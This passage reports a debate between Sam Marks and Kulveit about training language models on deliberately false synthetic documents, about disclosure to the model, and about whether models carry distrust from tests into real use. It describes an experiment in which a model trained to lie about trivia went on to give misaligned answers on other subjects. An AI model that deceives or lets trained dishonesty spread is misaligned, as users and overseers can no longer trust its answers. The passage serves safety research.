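Sam Marks, who co-wrote Anthropic's study of synthetic documents, accepts much of this for widely used models but not for research models. He argues that research models run in far fewer copies and that developers mainly need the trust of models that believe they are acting in the real world. Kulveit replies that safety experiments try to make tests look like real use, so a model that cannot tell them apart might carry its distrust from tests into real use. Marks concedes that he is uncertain about this.

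Marks recommends caution and disclosure for models in wide use. Developers could tell a model that they had altered some facts on a dangerous subject, without saying which ones. He compares this to a professor who announces on the first day that the course will include some false information to hinder misuse. He thinks most students would not feel seriously wronged or stop trusting the professor on other subjects. Kulveit finds this less reassuring, because the model would also learn from the announcement that its trainers are willing to corrupt its most trusted source of information. It might then start to doubt everything it learned from that source.

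Nobody appears to have tested which of them is right, but the trivia experiment gives a reason for caution. The instruction in Obvious Lies resembled a narrow disclosure, since it said that the model answered trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. Including it in training did not confine the dishonesty to trivia, and repeating it later brought out misaligned answers on other subjects. A disclosure might work better because it would tell the model that some documents are false, whereas the instruction ordered it to lie. Developers could test this by training models on the same false documents with and without a disclosure, then testing both models on unrelated subjects, with the disclosure present and absent.
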